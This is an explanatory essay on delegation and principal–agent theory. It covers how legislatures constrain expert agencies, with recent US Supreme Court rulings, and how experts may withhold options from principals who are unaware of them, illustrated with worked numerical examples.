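One reason to appoint an agent whose aims differ from one's own is to make a promise believable. A government may promise low inflation and later be tempted to break that promise to boost employment. If people expect this, they will raise prices and wages in advance. Kenneth Rogoff showed in 1985 that a government can reduce the problem by appointing a central banker who cares more about keeping inflation low than the government does.

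Repeated dealings provide another reason not to always support the closer ally. A centrist party may be unable to keep a radical party out of government for ever. Once the radicals hold office, the centrists can offer to support them in future if they moderate their policies now. The centrists could not make this offer if they had to support the closer ally every time.

These arguments depend on something the standard model leaves out, such as a promise the principal cannot keep on its own or a rival it cannot exclude. When neither is present, a principal still has good reason to prefer an ally.

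### What the council has to know

The council had to know the engineer's bias to calculate the cap of 90. If it believes the bias is 10 when it is really 40, its expected loss under that cap is 0.102, which is worse than the expected loss of 0.083 from ignoring the engineer and fixing the release at 50.

A council can allow for its uncertainty about the engineer's bias. Laussel and Long (2019), in *Tying the Politicians' Hands*, study voters who write a constitution without knowing which way future politicians will lean. They find that the voters should set both a minimum and a maximum. Greater uncertainty about the state widens the permitted range, while greater uncertainty about the politicians' bias narrows it. If the engineer is equally likely to want 10 too much or 10 too little, the best unbroken range is 10 to 90. It narrows to 20 to 80 if the bias is 20 in either direction.

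The council also needs to know which states are possible and how likely each one is. A cap of 90 is sensible if the town never needs a release above 100. In a flood that requires 150, an engineer who obeys the cap releases 60 too little. Germany's constitution limits the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35 per cent of GDP but allows a larger one in an emergency or severe economic crisis. An exception like this protects against some surprises, but someone has to decide when it applies.

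The model also assumes that the council knows every action the engineer could take. A limit on the amount of water does not restrict which outlet the engineer uses, so water from a side channel the council forgot could flood a farm even if the total stayed below 90.

Finally, the engineer has to stay within the limit. A gauge can show the council that a release has gone above 90, but if only the engineer can operate the gates, the council has no way to enforce the limit.

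## How do legislatures keep expert agencies within bounds?

Legislatures also have to enforce limits on better-informed agents, such as the agencies they set up to regulate medicines, banks or air traffic. This is harder when legislators disagree among themselves, because they may then be unable to reverse an agency's decisions.

Suppose the US Congress passes a law on a chemical in drinking water. The House of Representatives wants a limit of 10 parts per billion, the Senate wants 20 and the President wants 40. They compromise on 20 but leave the figure to an agency, which would prefer 50. The agency sets the limit at 40 because the House, Senate and President would all agree to reverse anything higher. Both chambers want a lower limit, but the President would veto any change, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Political scientists call the move from 20 to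 40 bureaucratic drift.

If the law had required a limit between 15 and 25, the agency would have had to stop at 25, because a court would have struck down a higher figure. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) argues that Congress often prefers to set such limits beforehand instead of relying on its power to overturn decisions later. Its example is a law that lets an agency set farm price supports from 60 to 90 per cent of a benchmark called parity. That range is a delegation set, like the range of releases for the dam.

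Legislatures also have other instruments, and each requires different information.

| Instrument | What someone has to know | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed statutes | The right policy, before events occur | Committees, staff, outside experts, lobbyists |
| Required procedures | Which groups a decision will affect, and what evidence it needs | Those groups |
| Routine inspection | What the agency is doing, even if nobody has complained | Auditors, committee staff, the agency's reports |
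| Complaints | Which decisions have harmed someone | The people harmed |
| Court review | Whether the agency stayed within its legal limits | The parties to the lawsuit |
| Appointments | A candidate's aims and competence | The candidate's record, colleagues and critics |
| Budgets | What the agency's work costs and achieves | Mainly the agency |
| Expiry dates | Whether the power is still worth having when it runs out | The agency and its critics |

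### Writing the answer into the law

Congress could have set a limit on workplace benzene in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, leaving the Secretary of Labor almost nothing to decide. But it would have needed to know the right limit for benzene, and then for every other dangerous substance, and to pass a new law whenever the evidence changed.

Legislators sometimes write more detailed rules for an agency than its task needs. The political scientist Terry Moe explains that today's majority may lose the next election and with it control of the agency. The majority can protect its policy by binding the agency with rules that the next majority will struggle to repeal, even if the agency then works badly.

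A detailed law can also hide who made the decisions. The Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930 set many specific tariff rates, but Congress largely let the industries concerned supply the numbers. In 1934, Congress gave the President power to change the rates.

Epstein and O'Halloran compare the choice to delegate to a firm's choice between making a part and buying it, which Williamson had studied. Airline safety is a natural subject to delegate because it is technical, Congress and the President both want fewer crashes, and everyone notices a failure, while legislators get little credit when planes land safely. Tax is technical too, but Congress writes tax law in great detail because doing so lets it give valuable tax breaks to particular industries. Legislators therefore consider what they would gain by keeping a decision as well as who knows most about it.

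### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for legislators to watch an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of the agency's work, for example through audits and hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, legislators let affected people examine the agency's decisions and complain to Congress or the courts, then look into the complaints.

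Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a year, of which ten go against the legislature's wishes, and committee staff have time to check 50. If they choose at random, they will find one bad decision every two years on average. If people complain about 40 decisions, including eight of the bad ones, the staff can check all 40 and find eight each year. The people complaining also do much of the work of finding the problem, and legislators can take credit for fixing it.

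Fire alarms work only for harms that someone notices. A farmer downstream of the dam will complain if a release floods a field, but the council needs an inspector to find a crack inside the spillway. A few companies that each stand to lose millions are also more likely to complain than a million people who each stand to lose a few dollars, so a legislature that relies on complaints may end up hearing mostly from industry.

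People must also learn of a decision in time to object. McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that required procedures help them do so. An American agency usually has to publish a proposed regulation, accept comments on it, and give reasons for the final version. These steps slow the agency down and let legislators learn who objects before the regulation takes effect. Legislators can see that water companies oppose a drinking-water rule, for example, without understanding the chemistry behind it.

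Procedures can also favour one side from the start, and one of their examples is the burden of proof. A drug company has to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that a chemical was hazardous before regulating it. When the evidence is unclear, the drug stays off the market but the chemical stays on sale. Congress can thus influence thousands of decisions about products that do not yet exist. It has to know whether it would rather keep out a safe product or allow a harmful one, but it can leave the facts about each product to the company or the agency.

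### Courts, appointments, budgets and expiry dates

A complaint has more force if the complainant can go to court, because Congress then doesn't need to pass anything. Any water company or residents' group that can sue can enforce the range of 15 to 25, and a judge can easily see that 40 lies outside it. A judge will find it harder to decide whether a limit leaves "an adequate margin of safety", a phrase from the federal law on air pollution, and may have to rely on the agency's own scientists.

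Legislators can instead try to choose an agent who shares their aims, as the ally principle recommends. In the United States, the President nominates agency heads and the Senate confirms them, so the person they agree on may not share the House's aims. A candidate's record is also an imperfect guide to how they will act after several years of working with the agency's experts.

Control over money gives legislatures a powerful but imprecise way to restrain agencies. Congress can forbid an agency to spend anything on a named purpose, which works well if legislators know exactly what they want to stop. A general budget cut might punish the water agency for drifting from what legislators intended, but it would also leave the agency with less money for water tests. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that agencies can obtain more money than they need because legislators depend on them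 for information about costs.

If an agency's power has an expiry date, the power ends when politicians cannot agree on a law to renew it, whereas normally it continues until Congress passes a law to remove it. An expiry date therefore helps whoever can best tolerate having no regulation. In the water example, the House wants the strictest limit and would lose the most if the limit lapsed, so it might renew the agency's power even though it dislikes a limit of 40.

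Congress once had a more direct remedy, the legislative veto, which let one or both chambers cancel an agency's decision without the President's signature. Either chamber could have used such a veto against the limit of 40. The Supreme Court ruled these vetoes unconstitutional in 1983.

### How much discretion do American laws give?

Epstein and O'Halloran measured how much freedom Congress leaves to the executive branch in 257 major laws from 1947 to 1992. They used summaries by *Congressional Quarterly*, a publication that covers Congress, to count each law's main provisions and the share that gave an agency or the President some discretion. They then checked which of 14 kinds of constraint the law contained. Their measure is

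discretion = share of provisions that delegate × (1 − share of the 14 constraints used).

Suppose a law on dam safety has 40 main provisions, and 16 of them let an agency decide something. The delegation share is 16 ÷ 40 = 0.4. If the law contains seven of the 14 constraints, its discretion is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. This is close to the average of 0.18 for the 257 laws. Only nine of those laws scored above 0.5.

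Some constraints were much more common than others.

| Constraint | Share of laws that used it |
|---|---|
| Special requirements for making rules or deciding cases | 79% |
| Reports | 55% |
| Time limits on the delegated power | 50% |
| Spending limits | 50% |
| Limits on appointments | 32% |
| Required consultation | 29% |
| Appeals by people the decision harms | 26% |
| Legislative veto | 13% |
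| Public hearings | 12% |
| Review by an outside body, such as an audit | 7% |

Twenty-five laws left no discretion. Some were simple, such as the one creating a holiday for Martin Luther King's birthday, but others were long, including a 1981 tax law with 80 main provisions. The laws that left the most discretion often dealt with defence, health or the environment.

On average, discretion was about 4 percentage points lower when the President's party did not control both chambers of Congress, a substantial difference given an average of 18. The ally principle predicts this. Discretion was higher on technical subjects, as expected if Congress delegates to obtain expertise. It was also higher when the committee in charge of a bill had views far from those of its party. The House seems to have preferred an agency's judgement to that of a committee it distrusted. The three effects were roughly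 similar in size.

This evidence shows that Congress varies how much discretion it gives agencies with the circumstances, but the reasons are less certain. Discretion was high in the 1960s, when Democrats mostly controlled both branches, and low in the 1980s, when the parties shared power, but those decades differed in many other ways. Although Jimmy Carter's party controlled both chambers throughout his presidency, Congress gave him less discretion than the pattern would predict. The number of hearings a committee held was one measure of how technical its subject was, but committees also hold hearings because a subject is controversial.

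The index gives every main provision equal weight. A clause that lets an agency choose the format of a form could count as much as one that lets it decide how clean the air must be. The Selective Service Amendments Act of 1969 scored 1, the highest possible, while the law that created NASA scored 0.51. The index is therefore more useful for comparing averages than for deciding which of two laws delegates more.

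Walters and Ash (2023), in *If We Build It, Will They Legislate?*, cite a later count by Pamela McCann and Charles Shipan, in which 99 per cent of major laws from 1947 to 2016 delegated some authority. The average score can still be low, because a law can delegate a little authority and place many constraints on its use.

### Who can afford to write long laws?

John Huber and Shipan, in *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), used a simpler measure, the number of words in a law. They compared American states' laws on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. The states all faced similar problems with the programme, so differences in length were more likely to reflect politics than subject matter.

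Legislatures wrote longer laws when they were in conflict with the governor and had the capacity to draft them. A part-time legislature with few staff may distrust the governor's health department as much as a full-time one does, but it has fewer people who can work out what the department should do instead. Laws tended to be shorter where legislators could control the agency in another way, such as with a legislative veto.

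Word count is a crude measure, as Walters and Ash acknowledge of length measures generally. "The limit shall be 20 parts per billion" is short and leaves no discretion, while a page of factors for the agency to consider may leave it almost complete discretion. Comparing laws on one subject reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Epstein and O'Halloran reached a similar conclusion about divided government using a different measure and different laws, which supports the finding.

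### Why would an official learn the job?

Legislatures delegate to obtain expertise, but officials must first acquire it, and much of what they learn is useless in any other job. In *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), Sean Gailmard and John Patty argued that some officials on fixed salaries still make the effort because they care about policy and discretion lets them use what they learn.

In an invented version of the dam problem, for example, the engineer doesn't know the right release and must study the river to find it. As before, the right release lies anywhere between 0 and 100 cubic metres a second, and the engineer wants 10 more than the council does. Studying the river counts as a loss of 0.05 for the engineer, in the same units as the earlier losses.

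| Releases the engineer may choose | Engineer's gain from learning | Does the engineer learn? | Council's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 0.083 | Yes | 0.010 |
| Up to 90 | 0.081 | Yes | 0.009 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.033 | No | 0.093 |
| Only 50 | 0 | No | 0.083 |

The range from 40 to 60 gives the worst result because it is too narrow to make learning worthwhile, but wide enough for an uninformed engineer to release 60 every week. If the council wants an expert, it has to set a range wide enough for the engineer to benefit from learning.

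An engineer who cared a tenth as much about the release would gain at most 0.008 and so would never study the river. Gailmard and Patty call officials who don't care about policy "slackers" and those who do "zealots". In their model, discretion motivates only zealots to become experts, so a legislature that wants an expert agency has to accept one with its own views on policy.

This extends Aghion and Tirole's result about effort from a single decision to a whole career. An official who spends five years learning about rivers can lose the benefit if a new majority takes the decision away or dismisses experts it dislikes. The miller who learned to grind new wheat faced the same hold-up problem. Secure employment protects the official's investment, but it also protects officials who slack off and makes appointments a weaker means of control.

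### Can courts make legislatures decide more?

Critics of delegation, such as the legal scholar David Schoenbrod, think Congress gives agencies power mainly to avoid blame. Legislators can take credit for promising clean air and then denounce the agency when its rules impose costs. On this view, courts should strike down laws that delegate too much, so that Congress has to make the hard choices itself.

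The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand that power to anyone else. In practice, the Supreme Court requires only that Congress give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. It has accepted instructions to act in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" rates. According to a *Harvard Law Review* comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine only twice, both times in 1935.

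State courts enforce the doctrine much more often, so Walters and Ash used them to test the critics' theory. They collected laws passed by state legislatures and nondelegation decisions by state supreme courts. They used a computer to count delegations and find signs of vagueness, such as words with many meanings. They then compared these measures with what each state's court had done in the previous two-year period.

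Some results supported the theory. When courts struck down more laws, legislatures later used fewer vague words and more definitions. Since 1950, legislatures have used more vague language in laws that delegate authority where courts upheld a larger share of the laws they reviewed.

Other results contradicted the theory. Over the whole period, a rise of 27 percentage points in the share of laws upheld was associated with about 11 per cent fewer delegations, although the theory predicts more. Since 1950, when courts have upheld fewer laws, legislatures have also used more language that only urges or hopes. This suggests that strict courts may lead legislators to replace an open grant of power with an unclear one. Walters and Ash estimate that nondelegation decisions explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in delegation.

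They ran 156 comparisons with a lenient test of significance. About 16 would pass by chance even if court decisions had no effect, so no single result should carry much weight. But if strict courts transformed how legislatures write laws, the effect should have been easier to find. An earlier study by Edward Stiglitz found no measurable effect.

One reason the effect may be small is that Congress may lack the majority to pass a new law even after a court takes a power away from an agency. This happened with the American ban on evictions during the Covid-19 pandemic. In June 2021, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the public health agency would need a new law to extend the ban beyond July. Supporters in Congress tried to pass one and failed. The agency extended the ban anyway, the Supreme Court struck it down, and Congress still did not pass a law.

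### Who fills the gaps in a statute?

American courts have changed how they limit agencies several times since 2021. Under the 1984 case *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if it was reasonable. In effect, the agency held the residual right to decide what Congress had left unclear. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended this practice and told judges to find the best reading themselves. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but an unclear phrase is no longer enough to do so. Judges now decide whether Congress has granted discretion and where its limits lie.

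The legal scholar Matthew Stephenson compared agencies and courts as interpreters in *Legislative Allocation of Delegated Power* (2006). An agency tends to treat different issues consistently at any one time but changes direction when a new President takes office. Courts tend to follow their earlier rulings, but different judges may lean in different directions on different issues.

Suppose a pollution law leaves four questions open. An agency might answer all four in industry's favour under one President and reverse all four under the next. Courts might decide two for industry and two against, and keep those rulings for decades. Stephenson argues that a legislator who fears losing on everything at once should prefer courts, while one who fears losing permanently on a single important question should prefer an agency, because a later President may reverse the decision. This argument does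 not depend on which interpreter knows more, so an agency's expertise is a further reason to choose it.

The Supreme Court has sometimes applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to do something of great economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used the doctrine to limit the EPA's power to regulate greenhouse gas emissions from power plants.

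In 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to make the nondelegation doctrine stricter. The case concerned charges that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects from telecommunications companies to subsidise service in poor and rural areas. The challengers argued that the charges were taxes and needed a tighter limit. The Court applied its usual test, under which Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power (U.S. Supreme Court, 2025). The FCC won by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*. The Court also approved the FCC's reliance on a private company, because the company only gave advice and the FCC kept the power to decide.

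The Court was stricter about a power that Congress had not clearly granted. President Donald Trump had used a 1977 emergency law to impose tariffs on nearly every country, and the rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145 per cent. The law let him "regulate" imports but did not mention tariffs. In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the law did not authorise the tariffs. The President's reading would have let him tax any product from any country, at any rate and for any length of time. Congress had previously delegated tariff powers explicitly and with strict limits. Six Justices agreed on the result, but only three relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought ordinary methods of interpretation were enough.

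Four months later, the U.S. Supreme Court weakened one of Congress's main ways of controlling who uses delegated power. Congress had put some agencies under commissioners whom the President could dismiss only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Court had approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), it overruled that decision and held that the President may dismiss the commissioners at will. It did not decide whether the same rule applies to the Federal Reserve, the American central bank.

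In the drinking-water example, an independent commission that preferred a limit of 20 would have kept it there. A President who can dismiss the commissioners can get a limit of 40 without changing the law. To take that power back, Congress would have to pass a new law, which the President could veto.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the decision, thought it quite possible that Congress would not have delegated so much if it had known that Presidents would control these agencies. He also pointed out that Presidents can remove job protection from more officials by classifying their work as policymaking. If Gailmard and Patty are right, officials who expect to lose that protection have less reason to become experts.

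The Court has not said whether these agencies can keep their broad powers after the change. A week before the *Slaughter* decision, it refused to hear a case about the EPA's climate authority. Clark (2026), in *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*, reported that the refusal avoided a wider dispute over limits on the power of Congress.

### How strong is the control?

Congress rarely punishes an agency by cutting its budget or rejecting a nominee. Political scientists once took this as a sign that Congress had little control over agencies. Weingast and Mark Moran replied in 1983 that punishment would also be rare if control were perfect, because an agency that fears punishment will behave well enough to avoid it. They tested the idea on the Federal Trade Commission and found that its choice of cases followed the views of the senators who supervised it. Moe objected that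 they had neglected other influences, including the President and the commission's own staff.

Counting legal constraints cannot settle this disagreement, because the count doesn't measure what people do in practice. An agency may send Congress a report that nobody reads, and a committee chair can change an agency's plans with a phone call, which the count would miss. The majority in *Slaughter* thought such influence was strong, and quoted a statement from an earlier opinion that freeing agencies from the President often makes them more subservient to Congress.

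Agencies can also use informal pressure. Gorsuch describes how the FCC chairman objected to a late-night host's remarks in September 2025 and suggested there would be more work for the agency if broadcasters did not act. Such a warning can change what a company does without a regulation open to public comment, and perhaps without a decision that anyone could challenge in court.

Even well-designed control of an agency may not serve the public. Epstein and O'Halloran assume that legislators choose how much to delegate with re-election in mind, and their data fit that assumption. A legislature can therefore keep an agency close to its own wishes and still give tax breaks to its supporters. Voters, in turn, have trouble controlling legislators, and they usually know even less than legislators do about the agency's work.

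Moe doubts that any procedures can fully solve the legislature's problem, because experts have their own interests and Congress cannot know exactly what they are doing or why. Fire alarms and courts reduce the problem by bringing in people who know more than Congress. But residents can object to a limit of 40 only if they have reason to think it is unsafe, and they may have none if only the agency's scientists understand the chemical.

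## What if the agent knows of options the principal has never thought of?

When the council capped the engineer's releases, it knew every amount the engineer could release. But experts often know of options the principal has never heard of, such as a supplier, a technique or an investment product. *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) adds this problem to the standard delegation model. The agent first chooses which unfamiliar actions to reveal. The principal then writes the delegation set, using only actions it can name. Finally, the agent observes the state and picks an action from the set. The agent often does best by revealing the extreme options and hiding the moderate ones.

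### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

A principal can list what the agent may do or what it may not do. Suppose weeds are choking the reservoir, and the council knows of three remedies: cutting by hand, cutting by machine and dosing the water with copper sulphate. It wants to rule out copper sulphate. If no other remedies exist, "cut by hand or by machine" and "do not use copper sulphate" have the same effect.

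Now suppose the engineer also knows of two options the council has never heard of, a herbicide that would kill the fish and a floating cover that would harmlessly block the weeds' light.

| Remedy | Under the permitted list | Under the forbidden list |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting by hand or by machine | Allowed | Allowed |
| Copper sulphate | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Herbicide, unknown to the council | Not allowed | Allowed |
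| Floating cover, unknown to the council | Not allowed | Allowed |

The forbidden list allows anything the council hasn't thought of. The permitted list rules out the herbicide, but it also rules out the cover.

The choice of list also affects what the engineer tells the council beforehand. Under a forbidden list, the engineer can already use the herbicide, and mentioning it could only lead the council to ban it. Under a permitted list, the engineer must name the cover to get permission to use it. Auster and Pavoni therefore concentrate on permitted lists.

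The council could instead try to permit unknown remedies by describing them, for example as "anything that does not harm fish". Whether this helps depends on facts the council doesn't know, since a remedy that spares the fish might make the water unsafe to drink.

### Hiding the middle

A permitted list gives the engineer a reason to reveal some options, but not all of them. Suppose the engineer buys pumps for the town from a list that the council approves. The right size for a job is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 kilowatts. Only the engineer can see the right size, and he always wants 20 kilowatts more. If we measure power in hundreds of kilowatts, this is the earlier problem of releases with a bias of 0.2. A council that knew all the pumps on the market would approve every one up to 80 kilowatts.

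Now suppose the council knows of a 70-kilowatt pump but of nothing between 70 and 90. The engineer tells it about every pump except those in that gap. The council must decide whether to approve the 90-kilowatt pump as well as the smaller ones. Approving it matters only for jobs where the engineer would choose 90 over 70, meaning those where the engineer wants more than 80. The right sizes for those jobs run from 60 to 100 and average 80. Since 70 and 90 are equally far from 80, the council is just willing to approve the larger pump. The engineer could remove any doubt by also revealing an 89-kilowatt pump, which the council would strictly prefer to stopping at 70.

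| | Council knows every pump | Engineer hides those between 70 and 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps the council approves | Up to 80 | Up to 70, and 90 |
| Engineer's expected loss | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Council's expected loss | 0.029 | 0.032 |

The engineer must now accept a slightly small pump when the ideal one is between 70 and 80 kilowatts, but gets a larger pump on the 40 per cent of jobs where the ideal is above 80. The engineer's loss falls by more than half, while the council's rises by about 8 per cent. The council still does much better than it would by buying the same pump for every job, so it has no obvious reason to suspect anything.

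The size of the gap depends on what the council already knows. If it had known of a 75-kilowatt pump, the engineer could have hidden only pumps between 75 and 85. If it had known of the 80-kilowatt pump, hiding others would not have helped, and the engineer would have revealed everything. If it had known of no pumps near 80, the gap would have been largest, from about 63 to 97, with a loss of 0.036 for the council and 0.007 for the engineer. With a larger gap, the engineer would have lost too many useful pumps in the middle. Auster and Pavoni show that the agent's preferred gap grows with the bias.

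A real council might notice the jump from 70 to 90 and approve "any pump up to 80 kilowatts". Auster and Pavoni accept that a principal who could describe the missing options, but was unsure whether they existed, would permit the whole range, so the agent's strategy works only on a principal who has not thought of them. Such an oversight is more plausible with investment products, which do not line up on an obvious scale as pumps do.

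In earlier work, Auster and Pavoni surveyed about 1,400 Italian retail investors. Those who knew less about finance reported that advisers had offered them fewer products, and they saw those products as more extreme. This fits the theory, but the evidence is indirect. Advisers may offer beginners fewer products to avoid confusing them, and beginners may find ordinary products extreme.

### Letting the agent propose more later

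The council could add a clause that lets the engineer look at a job and then propose a pump not on the list. The council can accept the proposal or insist on a pump from the list.

Suppose a job needs 55 kilowatts, so the engineer wants a 75-kilowatt pump and proposes one. The council has only just heard of this pump and does not realise that the engineer could have proposed one of 74 or 76 instead. It infers only that the engineer prefers 75 to both 70 and 90, which would be true for any job that needs between 52.5 and 62.5 kilowatts. On average over that range, the council does better with the new pump than with the list, so it accepts.

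Accepting is a mistake for this job. A council that knew every pump would realise that the job needs exactly 55 and would refuse, because the engineer would then buy the 70-kilowatt pump. But by the same reasoning the council accepts 85 when the engineer would otherwise have bought 90, and this reduces its loss by more than the mistake increases it. Over all jobs, the clause lowers the council's loss from 0.0317 to 0.0310 and the engineer's from 0.0097 to 0.0090.

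However, the engineer now has less reason to reveal pumps before the council writes the list. The engineer can propose the middle sizes later, one at a time, and so uses the first disclosure only to get the largest possible pump approved. If the council knows of a 50-kilowatt pump but nothing closer to 80, the engineer hides every pump between 50 and 110. The council approves the 110-kilowatt pump and later accepts any size in between that the engineer proposes.

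| Distance from 80 to the nearest pump the council knows | Council's loss with a fixed list | Council's loss with later proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0317 | 0.0310 |
| 20 | 0.0363 | 0.0347 |
| 30 | 0.0363 | 0.0383 |

In this example, the clause helps the council if it already knows of a pump within about 24 kilowatts (1.21 times the engineer's bias) of 80. These results assume the council accepts every proposal it would have been willing to add to the original list. A council may find it hard to tell whether the clause will help, because that depends on how much it has overlooked.

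### Unforeseen events

A principal can know every option and still overlook the conditions in which the agent would use some of them. In *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, Lei and Zhao (2021) studied an investor who has not thought of some states of the economy. An expert knows all the states and decides which to mention before the investor says which strategies are allowed.

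Suppose economic conditions run from 0, the safest, to 1, the riskiest, and higher-numbered strategies are more defensive. The expert wants the strategy's number to match the conditions, while the investor wants it to be 0.1 higher. If the investor has thought only of conditions between 0.5 and 0.6, the best single strategy seems to be 0.65. The investor can get the expert to choose it by forbidding everything between 0.35 and 0.65. The investor still allows the more aggressive strategies below 0.35, because the expert would not want them in any conditions the investor has thought of. If conditions turn out to be 0.2, the expert can use one of them.

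The expert has a reason not to mention the safer conditions. An investor who knew of every possibility would forbid all strategies below 0.2, which would raise the expert's expected loss from 0.0023 to 0.0027. If the investor had already thought of a range at least 0.2 wide, which is twice the bias, the expert would do best to reveal everything. Otherwise, the expert may reveal only some of the missing conditions. Lei and Zhao find that less aware investors tend to allow more strategies, which gives the expert more reason to keep them unaware.

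This result depends on the investor allowing any strategy that seems irrelevant, much as happens under a list of forbidden strategies. An investor who allowed only the strategies the expert seemed likely to need would have excluded the aggressive ones.

### Which facts do agents volunteer?

A principal may also be unaware of what a job could cost. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper (2025) studied a buyer who hires a contractor without having thought of some of the contractor's possible costs. The contractor can tell the buyer about more of these possible costs before the buyer offers terms.

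Suppose the council wants a tunnel relined and thinks the contractor's cost is either 40 or 50. The job is valuable enough that the council offers 50, which the contractor would accept in either case. A contractor whose cost is 70, because the rock is unusually hard, would refuse. So that contractor tells the council about hard rock, and the council raises its offer to 70. A contractor whose cost is 40 would also want the council to know about hard rock, because the higher offer would raise its profit from 10 to 30.

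But a contractor who can do the job for only 20 with a new machine would keep quiet about the machine. The original offer of 50 already gives that contractor a profit of 30, and a council that knew about the machine might hold out for a lower price.

In Francetich and Schipper's model, the buyer offers a menu of quantities and payments, which complicates the calculation, but the pattern is similar. If the buyer has overlooked only high costs, every contractor with one of those costs has a reason to tell the buyer. If the buyer has overlooked only low costs, no contractor mentions them. With more than three possible costs, some cheaper contractors may prefer not to mention the high ones, because the buyer might then conclude that the contractor is probably expensive and stop offering terms that suit a cheaper one.

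A council can therefore expect to hear why a job might cost more than it thought, but not why it might cost less.

### Silence

When people know what someone could have told them, they can learn from that person's silence. Suppose a buyer knows that builders near an old railway station sometimes find unexploded bombs, and that contractors can survey the ground. A contractor whose survey found nothing will show it to the buyer. The buyer will then suspect that a contractor who shows no survey has bad news. This gives contractors with only slightly bad news a reason to show their surveys too, since the buyer would otherwise suspect something worse. Economists call this unravelling.

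This argument breaks down if the buyer has never thought of bombs and so reads nothing into the missing survey. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper proved that a receiver who is unaware of an issue can infer nothing about it from the sender's silence.

Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, use the example of a bomb to show how little a contractor would need to say. The remark that the builders "may or may not" find one is true whatever happens. A buyer who had not thought of this possibility can, after hearing the remark, ask every contractor what dealing with a bomb would cost. The buyer therefore needs a way to reward useful disclosures that it cannot specify in advance.

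### Promising not to make the expert worse off

Piermont (2023), in *Iterated Revelation*, offers a method for a principal who has one expert and cannot pay for disclosures. In the paper's example, an investor chooses among three assets with a broker's help. The exchange rate is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, but the investor has not thought of making the choice depend on it.

| | Asset A | Asset B | Asset C |
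|---|---|---|---|
| Investor's payoff, favourable rate | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Investor's payoff, unfavourable rate | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Broker's payoff at either rate | 0 | 2 | 4 |

An investor who must choose one asset for both favourable and unfavourable exchange rates picks B, which is worth 3 on average to the investor and 2 to the broker. If the broker explains exchange rates, the investor will want A when the rate is favourable and B when it is not. That raises the investor's average to 5 but lowers the broker's to 1, so the broker does not explain them.

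Piermont's solution is for the investor to commit to B unless the broker agrees to replace it. The broker can then explain exchange rates without risking a payoff below 2. The investor looks for the best contract that the broker will accept, which is C at a favourable rate and B at an unfavourable one. It is worth 4 to the investor and 3 to the broker, so both gain. (Piermont's 2024 draft instead gives A at a favourable rate and C at an unfavourable one, but by its own payoffs that contract would be worth only 2 to the investor.)

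In the full scheme, this step repeats. The expert reveals something, the principal proposes a new contract, and the expert accepts it or keeps the old one. The process ends when the expert rejects a proposal or reveals nothing new. A cautious principal can propose the best acceptable contract in each round, as if the expert had nothing more to reveal. This maximises the principal's worst-case payoff without requiring the principal to guess what the expert hasn't revealed.

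The principal accepts a less favourable contract in exchange for the expert's disclosures, and an expert who reveals things slowly may be able to get even better terms. Suppose the investor is also unaware of asset B and so starts with A, which is worth nothing to the broker. If the broker reveals everything at once, the broker gets 1 and the investor gets 5. If the broker reveals B first and explains exchange rates only after the investor has committed to B, the broker gets 3 and the investor gets 4.

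The scheme requires the principal to make a binding promise to keep the old contract unless the expert agrees to change it. Piermont proves that, in this setting, any method that guarantees full disclosure must give the expert equivalent protection. Some principals cannot credibly offer that protection. For example, a politician redrafting a law probably cannot give a scientific adviser a veto over each new draft.

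Piermont also assumes that a disclosure adds new contracts without changing what the old ones are worth. This excludes many of the surprises that matter most. When the friend mentioned a revolution in Haiti, the investment's apparent value fell from 10 to 4.5. A principal who had promised to keep such an investment unless the expert agreed to replace it could regret the promise.

The scheme can also fail when each side knows something the other does not. Suppose the council knows of a plan worth 1 to itself and 2 to the engineer, while the engineer knows of one worth 1 to the engineer and 2 to the council. If both reveal their plans, the side whose plan is selected gets 1, but it would have gotten 2 by hiding that plan and getting the other side's. Without payments, no rule can always choose an efficient plan and also give both sides a reason to reveal what they know.

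### Paying the only person who reports a flaw

Payments make more schemes possible, especially when several experts compete. Herweg and Schmidt (2020), in *Procurement with Unforeseen Contingencies*, consider a buyer whose design for a building may contain flaws that only the builders can see. If the buyer awards the contract to the lowest bidder, a builder who spots a flaw does better to hide it, bid low to win the contract, and then charge a high price to fix the flaw once the buyer can no longer easily switch builders.

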